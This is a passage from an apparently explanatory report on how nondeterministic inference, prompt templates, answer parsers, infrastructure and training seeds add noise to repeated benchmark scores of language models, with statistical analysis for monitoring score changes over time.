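| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | MATH500 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the paper's abstract is a standard deviation, so the largest differences were greater. Across the six configurations with A100 GPUs, the reasoning model's BF16 scores on AIME ranged from 36.7 to 53.3 percent, a difference of five problems out of 30. In FP32 it scored 43.3 percent on all six. The abstract's 9,000-token difference in answer length is also a standard deviation, averaged over the AIME problems.

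For 30 problems at this accuracy, the binomial standard error is 9.1 points. An estimate from 12 runs is rough, but it provides no evidence that greedy decoding made this model's AIME score steadier than sampling would have. MATH500 scores varied much less, partly because the benchmark has 500 problems. In BF16, the reasoning model's text differed between configurations on almost every MATH500 problem, but its score changed by only about a point.

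### Short tool calls

In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) found far less variation. They ran three models through providers' interfaces, ten times each at temperature zero, on 150 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model can call the right software functions with the right arguments.

| Model | Tasks whose result ever changed | Standard deviation of the score |
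|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 150 (0.7%) | 0.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 150 (2.0%) | 0.7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 of 150 (2.7%) | 0.8 points |

The binomial formula would give more than 3 points for each model. (Rewording the prompts changed far more results than rerunning them did.)

The two studies' results differ partly because of the length of the answers. A function call is short, and Gemini wrote only 189 tokens of reasoning before it on average, while Yuan's reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens. A function call also leaves little choice of wording, so near ties should be rarer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of token probabilities on several types of GPU, likewise concludes that short answers and probabilities close to 0 or 1 make a model less sensitive to this noise.

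Hardware is another likely reason scores vary. Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware deliberately, while Chen and colleagues kept sending requests to the same services. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, running BF16 models on different types of GPU changed the output text for 31 to 100 percent of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. Batching the problems differently on a single type of GPU changed the text for at most about 25 percent of them.

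But Chen and colleagues could not confirm that their hardware stayed constant. The provider of the two Llama models returns a fingerprint with each answer that identifies the server configuration, and Chen and colleagues recorded 11 different fingerprints for one model and 8 for the other. Results with different fingerprints differed no more than results with the same fingerprint. Answer length is therefore the better-supported explanation, although some hardware changes may not alter the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues also warn against applying their result to multi-step agents, where one early difference can change everything that follows.

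### Remedies and their costs

Most remedies fix the order of addition or make the rounding errors smaller. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, now have deterministic modes. SGLang's mode builds on the batch-invariant kernels from Thinking Machines Lab, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Xin and colleagues measured the overhead of both modes and built a faster alternative, Detent, which keeps the fast kernels but stops the batch from affecting which one is used. *BlockLock* (2026) and *CoRun* (2026) instead keep the batch shape constant, which CoRun does by padding.

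These methods do not guarantee the same result on a different type of GPU. To get the same result across GPU types, Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores a model's parameters in BF16 but calculates in FP32. Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse also fixes the order of addition in the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic.

| Remedy | Protects against | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
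| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | Changing load | 42 to 55 seconds for a job that normally takes 26 |
| Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | Changing load | 1.6 to 10.3 times the normal time per token |
| Detent | Changing load | 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token |
| BlockLock | Changing load | 5 to 7 percent more time |
| FP32 throughout | Most differences in load and hardware | Twice the memory and time of BF16 |
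| LayerCast | Most differences in load and hardware | A third less memory than FP32 |
| ReproFuse | Nearly all differences in load and hardware | 1.2 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast |

Extra precision makes changed tokens rarer but does not rule them out. Cooper and colleagues found that the number of near ties falls in proportion to the margin, so making the rounding errors ten times smaller makes changed tokens ten times rarer. With ReproFuse, a difference between GPUs remained on one problem in one of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and the paper traces it to a part of the model that ReproFuse does not cover.

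Providers have had little reason to offer deterministic output to everyone. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that with batch-invariant kernels, a single request for deterministic output in a batch of 11 cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56 percent. The paper's alternative generates text at normal speed, periodically checks it against a slower deterministic calculation, and goes back to correct any mismatch. The newer methods make slowdown less of a reason to withhold determinism, but all of them have to run on the server. An outside tester can use them only if the provider offers them, or if the model's parameters are public and the tester can run the model themselves.

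Users may not be able to set the temperature to zero through an ordinary interface. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, notes that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models do not support the temperature setting. Some providers let users fix the random seed and return a fingerprint. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI offers both but warns that identical requests may still give slightly different outputs.

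An outsider can most dependably reduce this variation by sampling several answers to each problem and averaging their scores. The reasoning model's greedy BF16 scores ranged from 36.7 to 53.3 percent across the six A100 configurations, but its averages over 64 sampled answers per problem ranged only from 54.2 to 55.2 percent on the same configurations. However, this averaging required generating 64 times as many answers.

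A much cheaper test is available when a provider returns token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary even between identical requests, so the researchers average them over repeated requests. They then use a permutation test, which compares the difference between two sets of averages with the differences that appear when the requests are shuffled at random. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly sampling would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. However, only 23 percent of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities. The test responds to new hardware and software as well as to a new model, and it cannot show whether the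 system's abilities have changed.

### Noise that follows the server

For monitoring, the cause of this noise matters as much as its size, because errors may not be independent within a session or between sessions. All the items in a session run under similar traffic, which varies with the time of day and the day of the week. A hardware migration is worse because it can shift every later session in the same direction. If a provider had moved the reasoning model from two A100s with batches of 32 to four with batches of 16, its greedy score on AIME would have risen from 36.7 to 53.3 percent with no change to the model. A CUSUM cannot distinguish a lasting rise like that from a real improvement.

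Very steady scores make the problem worse if the evaluator takes the baseline standard deviation from reruns on one configuration. For Llama 3.1 8B in the tool-calling study, that standard deviation is 0.21 points. If a migration permanently turns one of the 150 tasks from wrong to right, every later score rises by 0.67 points, or 3.2 standard deviations. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would typically signal a change at the second session after the migration.

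Some apparent hardware noise comes from the prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When their runs spanned two days, the model produced different texts on different GPUs for up to 37.6 percent of problems, although none would have differed with a fixed date. A weekly monitor using that template would send a slightly different prompt in every session.

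Fixing the random seed on a fully deterministic server would remove the variation, but the repeated score could still be far from the system's average. On the example probe set with success rates of 95 and 25 percent, a single session's score has a standard deviation of 3.4 points. With a fixed seed, the evaluator gets the same draw from that distribution every week. The reasoning model's greedy AIME score of 43.3 percent in FP32 was just as repeatable, but the model's average over 64 sampled answers was about 54 percent.

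In a deterministic set-up, any difference in the output shows that the system has changed, because an unchanged system returns exactly the same text. It is much harder to tell whether the system has improved. Even a trivial update can flip near ties between tokens throughout the probe set, which has the effect of resampling many of the answers. If all of them are resampled, the difference between the old and new scores has a standard deviation of 4.8 points, even when the chance of success on every item is unchanged. Rerunning the same seed would give the same difference, so the evaluator would need answers from other seeds to find out whether performance had really changed.

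## How far do rewording the prompt and changing the answer format move a score?

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can also change the answers. In recent models, rewording usually moves the average score by no more than a few points. Shifts of tens of points do occur, but they often come from the answer format or the program that marks the answers.

### Wording, layout and parser

An evaluation puts each question into a template, which supplies the instructions, the layout and the labels for the answer options. A program called a parser then extracts the answer from the model's reply so that it can be compared with the answer key. A change to the template or the parser can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

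Changing "Solve the problem" to "Give the solution to the problem" might lead a model to write only a number, without any working, and get it wrong. Numbered options can also cause errors. Suppose a question asks how many moons Mars has, and the options run from "(1) four" and "(2) one" to "(4) two". A model that replies "2", meaning two moons, is right, but the program records option 2 and marks it wrong. Lettered options would avoid this confusion. Even when the prompt is clear, a strict parser can reject a correct answer. If it accepts only replies that begin with the correct letter, it rejects "The answer is B" because that reply begins with T.

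Some format changes alter the task. On *EduArt* (2026), a set of art history questions from teaching materials and exams, models that score above 94 percent on multiple choice can fall below 25 percent when they have to complete a text, and below 10 percent when they have to find errors in one. Recognising an answer is easier than producing it. An evaluator who switches between these formats needs a new baseline, because the scores come from different tests.

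### Early measurements

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only punctuation, spacing, capital letters and the style of option labels, such as (A) or [A]. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks and recorded the spread between the best and worst scores. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest difference was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Formatting still affected scores with larger models, instruction tuning or more worked examples in the prompt. These scores came from ranking the valid options by the probability the model gave them. The spreads were larger when a reply counted as correct only if it began with the expected answer.

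Unlike a standard deviation, a spread grows as researchers try more formats. For ten draws from a normal curve, the expected spread is about 3.1 standard deviations, so a spread of 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 2.4 points.

According to Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, *State of What Art?* (2024) similarly found that paraphrasing instructions changed the ranking of models as well as their scores, across 20 models and 39 tasks. To measure how robust a model is to rewording, *State of What Art?* recommends averaging its scores over a large collection of prompts. To choose a model for a product, it recommends comparing the scores that models get with their own best prompts.

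### Newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) included two commercial models from 2025. For each kind of change, the table gives the largest drop, in points, that any one change caused, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, extra spaces, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
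| Spaces, quotation marks or newlines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Each figure is for the worst variant in its group, so a typical variant would lower the score less. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look weaker than it is. But another language model wrote the paraphrases, which the researchers suggest may have made some questions easier by standardising their language. Typos matter less for monitoring, since a fixed probe set does not acquire new ones.

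Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of the marks into an item part and a prompt part, much as Wang did for items and sampling. Prompt changes accounted for more than a quarter of the variance for the commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. But they ran each condition only once, so the prompt part includes any sampling noise and is an upper limit on the effect of prompt changes. It also describes marks on single items, and gains on some items can cancel losses on others in the average score.

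Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a much smaller effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. Four versions of the prompt gave scores between 83.9 and 85.3 percent, and prompt wording accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance of the estimated score. The range of 1.4 points is more informative than that percentage for tracking one system over time, because most of the remaining variance came from the choice of questions and from differences between the three models tested. Neither varies when an evaluator gives one system the same questions every week.

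Messing also tried a fifth version, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many replies ran into the length limit, and Messing excluded this version from the analysis. Including it and marking the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7 to 70 percent, making MMLU look extremely sensitive to wording.

### How much comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring methods of this kind. They tested seven models with 12 templates that differed in wording, option labels and the way they asked for a reply. With the option ranking that Sclar and colleagues had used, Gemma-2 scored from 25 to 90 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points. When a judge model compared Gemma-2's written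 answers with the key, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The two methods differ in more than strictness, because option ranking never lets the model write a reply, but the result still shows that a template can sharply lower a score while barely changing the accuracy of the model's written answers.

A conventional program can sometimes replace a language model judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. Its scores were about as steady across templates as the judge's. Judges can also add variation. The Gemini model's scores on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation across templates of 0.5 points with a GPT judge and 2.0 with a Gemini judge.

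Sadrieh tested fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that the gap between the best and worst templates was smaller when the program ranked the options than when the models had to write an answer. Ranking hides a model's failure to follow the instructions because the model only has to give the correct option a higher probability than the others. Option ranking can therefore exaggerate or conceal a template's effect, depending on how well the template suits the scoring.

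Even with better scoring, the marks on individual questions can change from one prompt template to another while the average holds steady. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark, each asked with all 12 templates. The share of questions on which all 12 answers received the same mark ranged from 52 percent on GPQA, a set of science questions, to 88 percent on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge.

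Sadrieh calculated the gap between the best and worst template on each question, averaged these gaps, and compared the result with the gap between the highest and lowest overall template scores. The two would be equal if one template were always best and another always worst. On average, the gap in overall scores was 54 percent smaller than the question-level gap, because different templates suited different questions.

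### A ratio of 58 that should be about 4.5

Chen and colleagues, whose reruns of short tool calls at temperature zero were nearly identical, also tested four prompt variants. One collapsed the spacing, one began with a general instruction to use the tools, one put labels around the request, and one ended with an instruction to answer through the function-calling interface. They ran each variant five times on the same 150 tasks. Average scores varied little, from 79.7 to 81.7 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 71.5 to 73.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 81.7 to 81.9 for Llama 3.3 70B.

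Yet the paper's abstract gives the variation from prompts as 11 to 58 times the variation from reruns, a ratio that mixes two scales. The rerun figure is the standard deviation of differences between whole-run scores, each averaged over 150 tasks, while the prompt figure is the standard deviation of differences on single tasks. Averaging 150 independent differences divides their standard deviation by √150, or about 12. The ratio would therefore be about 12 even if changing the prompt had the same effect as rerunning it, and about 24 with 600 tasks.

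A table in an appendix to the paper gives rerun figures for single tasks, which allow a like-for-like comparison. According to the caption, these figures are not comparable with the whole-run figures. The table pools two values for each Llama model.

| Model | Published ratio | Single-task SD, reruns | Single-task SD, prompts | Like-for-like ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 3.7 points | 16.3 points | 4.5 |
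| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 11 points | 18.5 points | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 10.1 points | 10.0 points | 1.0 |

Dividing the prompt figures by √150 instead gives nearly the same ratios, from 0.9 to 4.7. For the larger Llama model, then, rewording the prompt caused no more variation than repeating it unchanged.

Squaring a single-task standard deviation gives roughly the share of tasks whose result changed, because each difference is 1, 0 or −1. In a typical comparison of two prompts, about five of Gemini's 150 tasks changed result, compared with about two between reruns. Gains and losses nearly cancelled. The four prompt averages had a standard deviation of 0.9 points for Gemini, 0.8 for the smaller Llama and 0.1 for the larger one. These are the figures that matter for a monitor, although four mild variants don't cover every reasonable way to write a prompt.

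### Keeping one template

A score from one template has three parts:

score = A + b + noise,

where A is the system's expected score averaged over all reasonable templates and b is what it gains or loses with this one. If the evaluator always uses the same template and b stays the same, b cancels between sessions, just as the choice of items does.

Problems arise when b changes. An evaluator can avoid some causes by freezing the parser and the template, and by saving every raw reply so that old replies can be marked again if the parser has to change. But a change in the system can also alter b. Suppose an update leaves a system's knowledge untouched but makes it write longer replies, and the parser fails to read 5 percent of its correct answers. On a probe set with an average of 60 percent, the score falls to 57. With a session standard deviation of 3.4 points, a CUSUM for declines with k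 = 0.5 and h = 5 would signal after about 13 sessions on average. The system's behaviour has changed, so the alarm is correct, but an evaluator would be wrong to read it as a loss of ability.

Replacing the underlying model is riskier, because different models do best with different formats. Sclar and colleagues compared two Llama models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters. When one model led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format about 14 percent of the time. A monitor that uses only one template could therefore show a decline where most other templates would show an improvement.

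For agents, the counterpart of the prompt template is the harness, the software that supplies the system prompt and tools and runs the agent's loop. Messing reanalysed results for 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and estimated that how well a particular model suits a particular harness shifts scores with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If these shifts are independent, replacing one model with another under the same harness typically adds an error of 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points, to the measured change. An update to the same model would probably alter the fit less, but Messing's data cannot show how much less.

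### Drawing templates at random

An evaluator can instead draw a new template for each session. The score then no longer depends on one arbitrary choice, but b varies from week to week and adds noise. If b has a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the value derived from the older format experiments, the session standard deviation rises from 3.4 to √(3.4² + 2.4²), or 4.2 points. A CUSUM scaled to this larger standard deviation needs about 15 sessions to detect a gain of 3.4 points, compared with about 10 for a frozen template.

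Adding more questions does not reduce this extra noise if they all share the same template. Messing shows this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. When one judge model with one prompt scored 100 of these comparisons, the usual 95 percent intervals had reasonable coverage of the average over all judges and prompts. At 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained that average only 78 percent of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around the result for that one judge and prompt.

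Using several templates in each session does help. If four random templates each cover a quarter of the items, the template part of the standard deviation falls from 2.4 to 1.2 points and the total to 3.6, which brings the delay down to about 11 sessions. Drawing a separate template for every item reduces the shared part to about 0.2 points. Some noise remains because individual items respond differently to different templates, but it averages out across items much as sampling noise does. (Recording which template went with each answer also lets the evaluator estimate the template variance.)

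A fixed panel of templates has some of the advantages of both methods. If the evaluator pairs the same four templates with the same items every week, the choice of templates adds no variation between sessions, and the templates' biases partly cancel. For a system that does not learn from the test, this is usually better than drawing new templates each week, because it requires no more answers and does not change the detection delay.

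### When the system learns the wording

A system that keeps learning may adapt to a frozen template or a fixed panel. Its score then rises because it has learned what kind of reply scores well, even if it can do nothing new outside the test.

Chen and colleagues' failure counts show how large such a gain could be. Llama 3.1 8B made 130 malformed tool calls in 1,500 attempts, which accounted for 30 percent of its failures. These calls failed before the program checked the function and its arguments. If the model learned to write valid calls and all 130 turned out to be correct, its score would rise by 8.7 points. Malformed calls made up less than 1 percent of Gemini 3.5 Flash's failures, so the same kind of learning would hardly change its score. Whether the gain counts as a new ability depends on the purpose of the test. An agent that writes valid calls is more useful, but a model's score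 on a test of chemistry knowledge should not depend on its punctuation.

Sadrieh's training experiments are indirect evidence that models adapt to particular wordings. Some models were trained on one template per dataset and others on several. The single-template models did worse on new examples from the same datasets, presented in all the main templates, and the gap was wider than on entirely new tasks. Sadrieh attributes the wider gap to the templates these models had not seen. But the models trained on several templates also trained for more steps, and all the models received the correct answers during training, which a deployed system may never get from a probe set. The experiments did not follow any system through repeated tests.

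Unfamiliar templates can reveal this kind of adaptation. If the score rises by eight points with the frozen wording but by only one point with wordings new to the system, most of the gain is specific to the frozen wording. Confirming such a difference takes many answers. With one session of each kind before the gain and one after, the difference between the two gains has a standard deviation of 2 × 3.4, or 6.8 points, from sampling noise alone. Ten sessions of each kind before and after reduce it to about 2.2 points, not counting variation among the new templates. If the system has memorised the questions themselves, its score can be inflated even with new wording.

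## Which errors are shared within a session or carried over to the next one?

An evaluator can reduce sampling noise by adding items, because a lucky answer to one question has no effect on the next. Many other errors affect several answers at once. If the server is faulty during a session, every item runs on it, and a probe set four times as long would not reduce the resulting error.

| What the error reaches | Example | What averages it out |
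|---|---|---|
| One answer | The model happens to sample a wrong step | More answers |
| A group of related items | A code repository fails to install, so every task in it fails | More groups |
| One whole session | Heavy traffic makes an agent's requests time out | More sessions |
| Many sessions in a row | A new version of the grader, the harness or the system itself | More versions |

A session effect is an error that shifts the scores of many items in one session together. Some are gone a week later, while others, such as those caused by a changed prompt template, last until someone changes the template again.

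### The design effect

Take m answers that share a source of error, such as ten tasks on the same code repository. Each mark has variance σ². The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of that variance that all the answers in the group have in common, so any two of them have a covariance of ρσ². The sum of the m marks contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, which gives it a variance of

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ².

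Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average mark:

(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part before the brackets is what the variance would be if the m answers were independent. The factor in brackets is the design effect, the amount by which the shared error multiplies that variance. The same factor applies to the average of many groups if the groups are the same size and independent of one another.

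Suppose the 100-item probe set has ten tasks on each of ten repositories. When a repository installs, half of its tasks have a 95 percent chance of success and half have a 25 percent chance. In any session, each repository has a 5 percent chance of failing to install, which makes all ten of its tasks fail. The score then has a standard deviation of 5.3 points, compared with 3.7 points if installation failures affected each task independently at the same rate. The intraclass correlation is 0.12 and the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.12, or 2.1.

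A hard repository doesn't add to this variance, because its difficulty cancels when sessions are compared. A monitor is affected by how the marks vary together around each item's own average.

Repeated answers to the same item are also correlated. On the same probe set, item variance makes up 0.1225 of a total variance of 0.24, so two answers to the same item have an intraclass correlation of 0.51. With five answers per item, the design effect is 3.0 for an evaluator who wants to generalise to new items. If the evaluator only wants to compare sessions on these items, the item variance again cancels.

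### A correlation below 0.001

When an error affects the whole session, m is the number of items in the probe set, and even a very small correlation matters. At 60 percent accuracy, the average of 400 independent marks has a standard deviation of 2.45 points. Now add a session effect with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. As a fraction its variance is 0.015², or 0.000225, and dividing by the variance of a single mark gives

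ρ = 0.000225 / 0.24 ≈ 0.00094.

The design effect is 1 + 399 × 0.00094, or 1.37, which raises the standard deviation from 2.45 to 2.87 points. Two answers from the same session are almost uncorrelated, but 400 answers contain 159,600 ordered pairs, and their small covariances add up.

| Items | SD without session effect | Design effect | SD with session effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.90 points | 1.09 | 5.12 points |
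| 400 | 2.45 points | 1.37 | 2.87 points |
| 1,600 | 1.22 points | 2.50 | 1.94 points |
| 10,000 | 0.49 points | 10.4 | 1.58 points |

Adding more items cannot reduce the standard deviation below 1.5 points. A session of any length gives at most as much precision as 1/ρ independent answers, which is 1,067 here.

These figures assume a fresh sample of items each time. When the items are fixed, session effects matter more because there is less other noise. On 400 items with success rates of either 95 or 25 percent, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and the same session effect raises it to 2.3. That is a 77 percent increase in variance, compared with 37 percent when the items are sampled afresh.

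### What moves a whole session

Tests of agents have more sources of shared error than tests of written answers, because the agent works inside a computer environment that the evaluator has to supply. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same and changed only the computing resources. The strictest of six set-ups killed a task's container (its isolated working environment) as soon as it went over the recommended limits, and the most generous had no cap. The success rate was 6 points higher with no cap than in the strictest set-up.

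Only part of the gain came from avoiding crashes. Raising the ceiling to three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8 to 2.1 percent of tasks, but the success rate did not rise significantly because most of the agents that crashed had been heading for a wrong solution anyway. Removing the ceiling cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4, as the extra memory let agents use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any code. Moving to a bigger machine therefore makes the test easier as well as more reliable. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Giving agents five times the baseline added only 1.54 points.

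Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly in heavy traffic. The company did not measure this. It recommends that evaluators run a test at several times on several days to average over such variation in scores they plan to publish.

The effects of a benchmark update on scores last longer. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set new limits on time, processors and memory, repaired some tasks, and removed those that had become too easy. It had fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, which helps anyone starting a new series of scores, but its scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. For example, if a system solves an average of 60 out of 100 tasks, removing ten that it always solves lowers its average to 50 out of 90, or 55.6 percent, in every later session, even though the system hasn't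 changed. Distinguishing a changed test from a changed system takes extra measurements, such as running both versions of the benchmark for a while.

Provider faults can also last for several sessions. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three infrastructure bugs that had degraded Claude's answers since August. According to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, the bugs sent requests to the wrong servers, corrupted some of the output with random characters, and, through a faulty compiler, made the model drop the most probable next token. The routing bug began on August 5 and got worse on August 29, after Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic, according to *LLM Day-to-Day Degradation*, a guide for users of Claude's coding tool. A weekly monitor would have run about four sessions while that bug was present. Averaging those sessions would have reduced the sampling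 noise but not the error caused by the bug.

### A physics question every three hours

The most detailed evidence of a regular session effect comes from Tschisgale and Wulff's *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance* (2026). They asked a fixed version of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice question ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025. The question, from the German Physics Olympiad, was about how long two batteries can power two light bulbs in various circuits. One of the four options was correct, and the model earned a quarter of a point for each option it correctly chose or left out. The prompt stayed the same throughout, and the temperature was always 1.

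After a day of lost data, they had 6,930 answers, with a mean score of 0.632. They found no overall drift. To look for rhythms, they averaged each batch of ten and applied Fourier analysis, which breaks a series down into waves of different periods and measures how strong each one is. Six waves stood out:

| Period | Amplitude (score from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| 7.3 days | 0.0159 |
| 5.5 days | 0.0145 |
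| 30.9 hours | 0.0150 |
| 21.0 hours | 0.0165 |
| 9.6 hours | 0.0151 |
| 8.6 hours | 0.0144 |

By their calculation, these waves account for 20.3 percent of the variance of the series. The combined waves swing by 0.139 from their lowest point to their highest, or about 14 percentage points. A typical swing is smaller, because that range covers a long period, including moments when several waves peak together.

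There was no peak at 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this with a daily rhythm whose shape varies by day of the week, which can produce waves at about 21 and 28 hours instead of one at 24. Scores were generally higher between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. in Germany, which includes most of the North American night. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that heavy traffic may lead the provider to save computation in ways that lower the quality of answers, though they call this reasoning speculative.

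### How strong is the evidence for a rhythm?

A check on the variance suggests a much smaller effect. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers should have one of 0.260/√10, or 0.082. The observed figure was 0.083. That gives a design effect of about 1.02, an intraclass correlation of about 0.002 and a session effect of about one point. With roughly 700 batches, any session effect from zero to about three points would fit the data. Waves that made up 20.3 percent of the variance would have a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

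Part of the discrepancy arises because Tschisgale and Wulff calculated the share by adding up the squared amplitudes without halving them, although a wave with amplitude A has a variance of A²/2. With the amplitudes in the table, the six waves account for about 10 percent of the variance and have a combined standard deviation of 2.6 points, just inside the range the check allows.

Choosing the strongest waves inflates the remainder. To decide which waves stood out, the researchers shuffled the series 1,000 times and, for each frequency, set a threshold that 5 percent of the shuffled series exceeded. But they tested about 88 frequencies separately, so pure noise would exceed the threshold at four or five of them on average. If the frequencies were independent, it would do so at six or more in about 28 percent of series. Noise also puts some variance at every frequency, so six frequencies that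 exceeded the threshold by luck would still account for more than a tenth of the total variance.

The match with the predicted periods is also weak evidence. A daily rhythm with weekly variation should produce waves with periods of 21 and 28 hours. The 21.0-hour wave fits, but the 30.9-hour wave is well away from 28. For the 9.6-hour wave, Tschisgale and Wulff combine a twelve-hour rhythm with a weekly one and expect periods of 10.6 and 9.2 hours, but the correct periods are 12.9 and 11.2 hours. More complicated combinations are possible, but their periods are so close together that almost any wave would be near one of them.

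Even if scores on this question follow a rhythm, the average over a probe set might not show it. A server change could raise scores on circuits and lower them on algebra, and only the part of its effect that most items share would move the average. Batching, which makes answers at temperature zero depend on server traffic, is an unlikely cause, because there is no reason to expect rounding errors to favour wrong answers. To cause a rhythm, traffic would have to change something else, such as the precision of the model that handles the request. Anthropic's 2025 account denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or the time of day, but that denial doesn't cover GPT-4o, which is OpenAI's model. Tschisgale and Wulff propose running the same test on a local model whose server has no other users, where a rhythm caused by traffic should disappear.

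No replication seems to have appeared yet. The closest comparison is a small check in *Agents of Discovery* (2025), which ran GPT-4.1 agents on a data-analysis task over five days, including a weekend. The model responded faster at the weekend, presumably because there was less traffic, but the average results stayed fairly stable. Five days are too few to rule out a weekly cycle, and the comparison leaves out failed runs, of which there were five on the Monday and four on the Wednesday. Tschisgale and Wulff also cite two studies, one on radiology questions and one on physics problems, that found differences between answers collected a month or more apart. These differences suggest slower changes, but they don't show whether there is a daily cycle.

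The data are consistent with a session effect of about one point or with none. A monitor can easily guard against a daily or weekly rhythm by running every session at the same hour on the same weekday, so that the rhythm adds the same amount to each score. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend that researchers who want a model's long-run average collect ten answers to each question every hour for a week. That is 1,680 answers per question, or 168,000 for a probe set of 100 items.

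### Updates that scatter the score

A system that learns between sessions has another source of lasting error. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two training runs with the same data and settings produce slightly different models. An update can therefore raise or lower a score by chance, and that change lasts until the next update.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured this after several weeks of trying to improve a model they had trained to reason in Greek. They ran the same training three times on a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing only the random seed, which determined the order of the examples and the starting values of the parameters added for training. All three models then answered the same 1,000 questions with greedy decoding.

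| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

Scores from different training runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7, larger than the effect of any change to the data or training method that was tried. The usual sampling error for 1,000 questions was put at ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was estimated to be roughly twice as large. An error bar that covers only the sampling of questions would therefore miss the larger source of error in a comparison of two models that were each trained once.

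With only three runs, the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The scores look more like two similar results and one failure than even scatter. Most of the failure was in logic, where the models had to label statements as true, false or unknown. In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model labelled correctly from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, because it was much more likely to answer "unknown". The researchers do not regard this as a loss of reasoning ability. Other behaviour hardly varied. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length was between 132 and 152 words.

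Smaller updates produce less scatter in scores. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that a one-billion-parameter model's ARC-Challenge score stayed within a range of 1.7 points over its last 30 training checkpoints. For 30 draws from a normal curve, that range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Consecutive checkpoints from one run share nearly all of their training, so they should differ less than models from separate runs.

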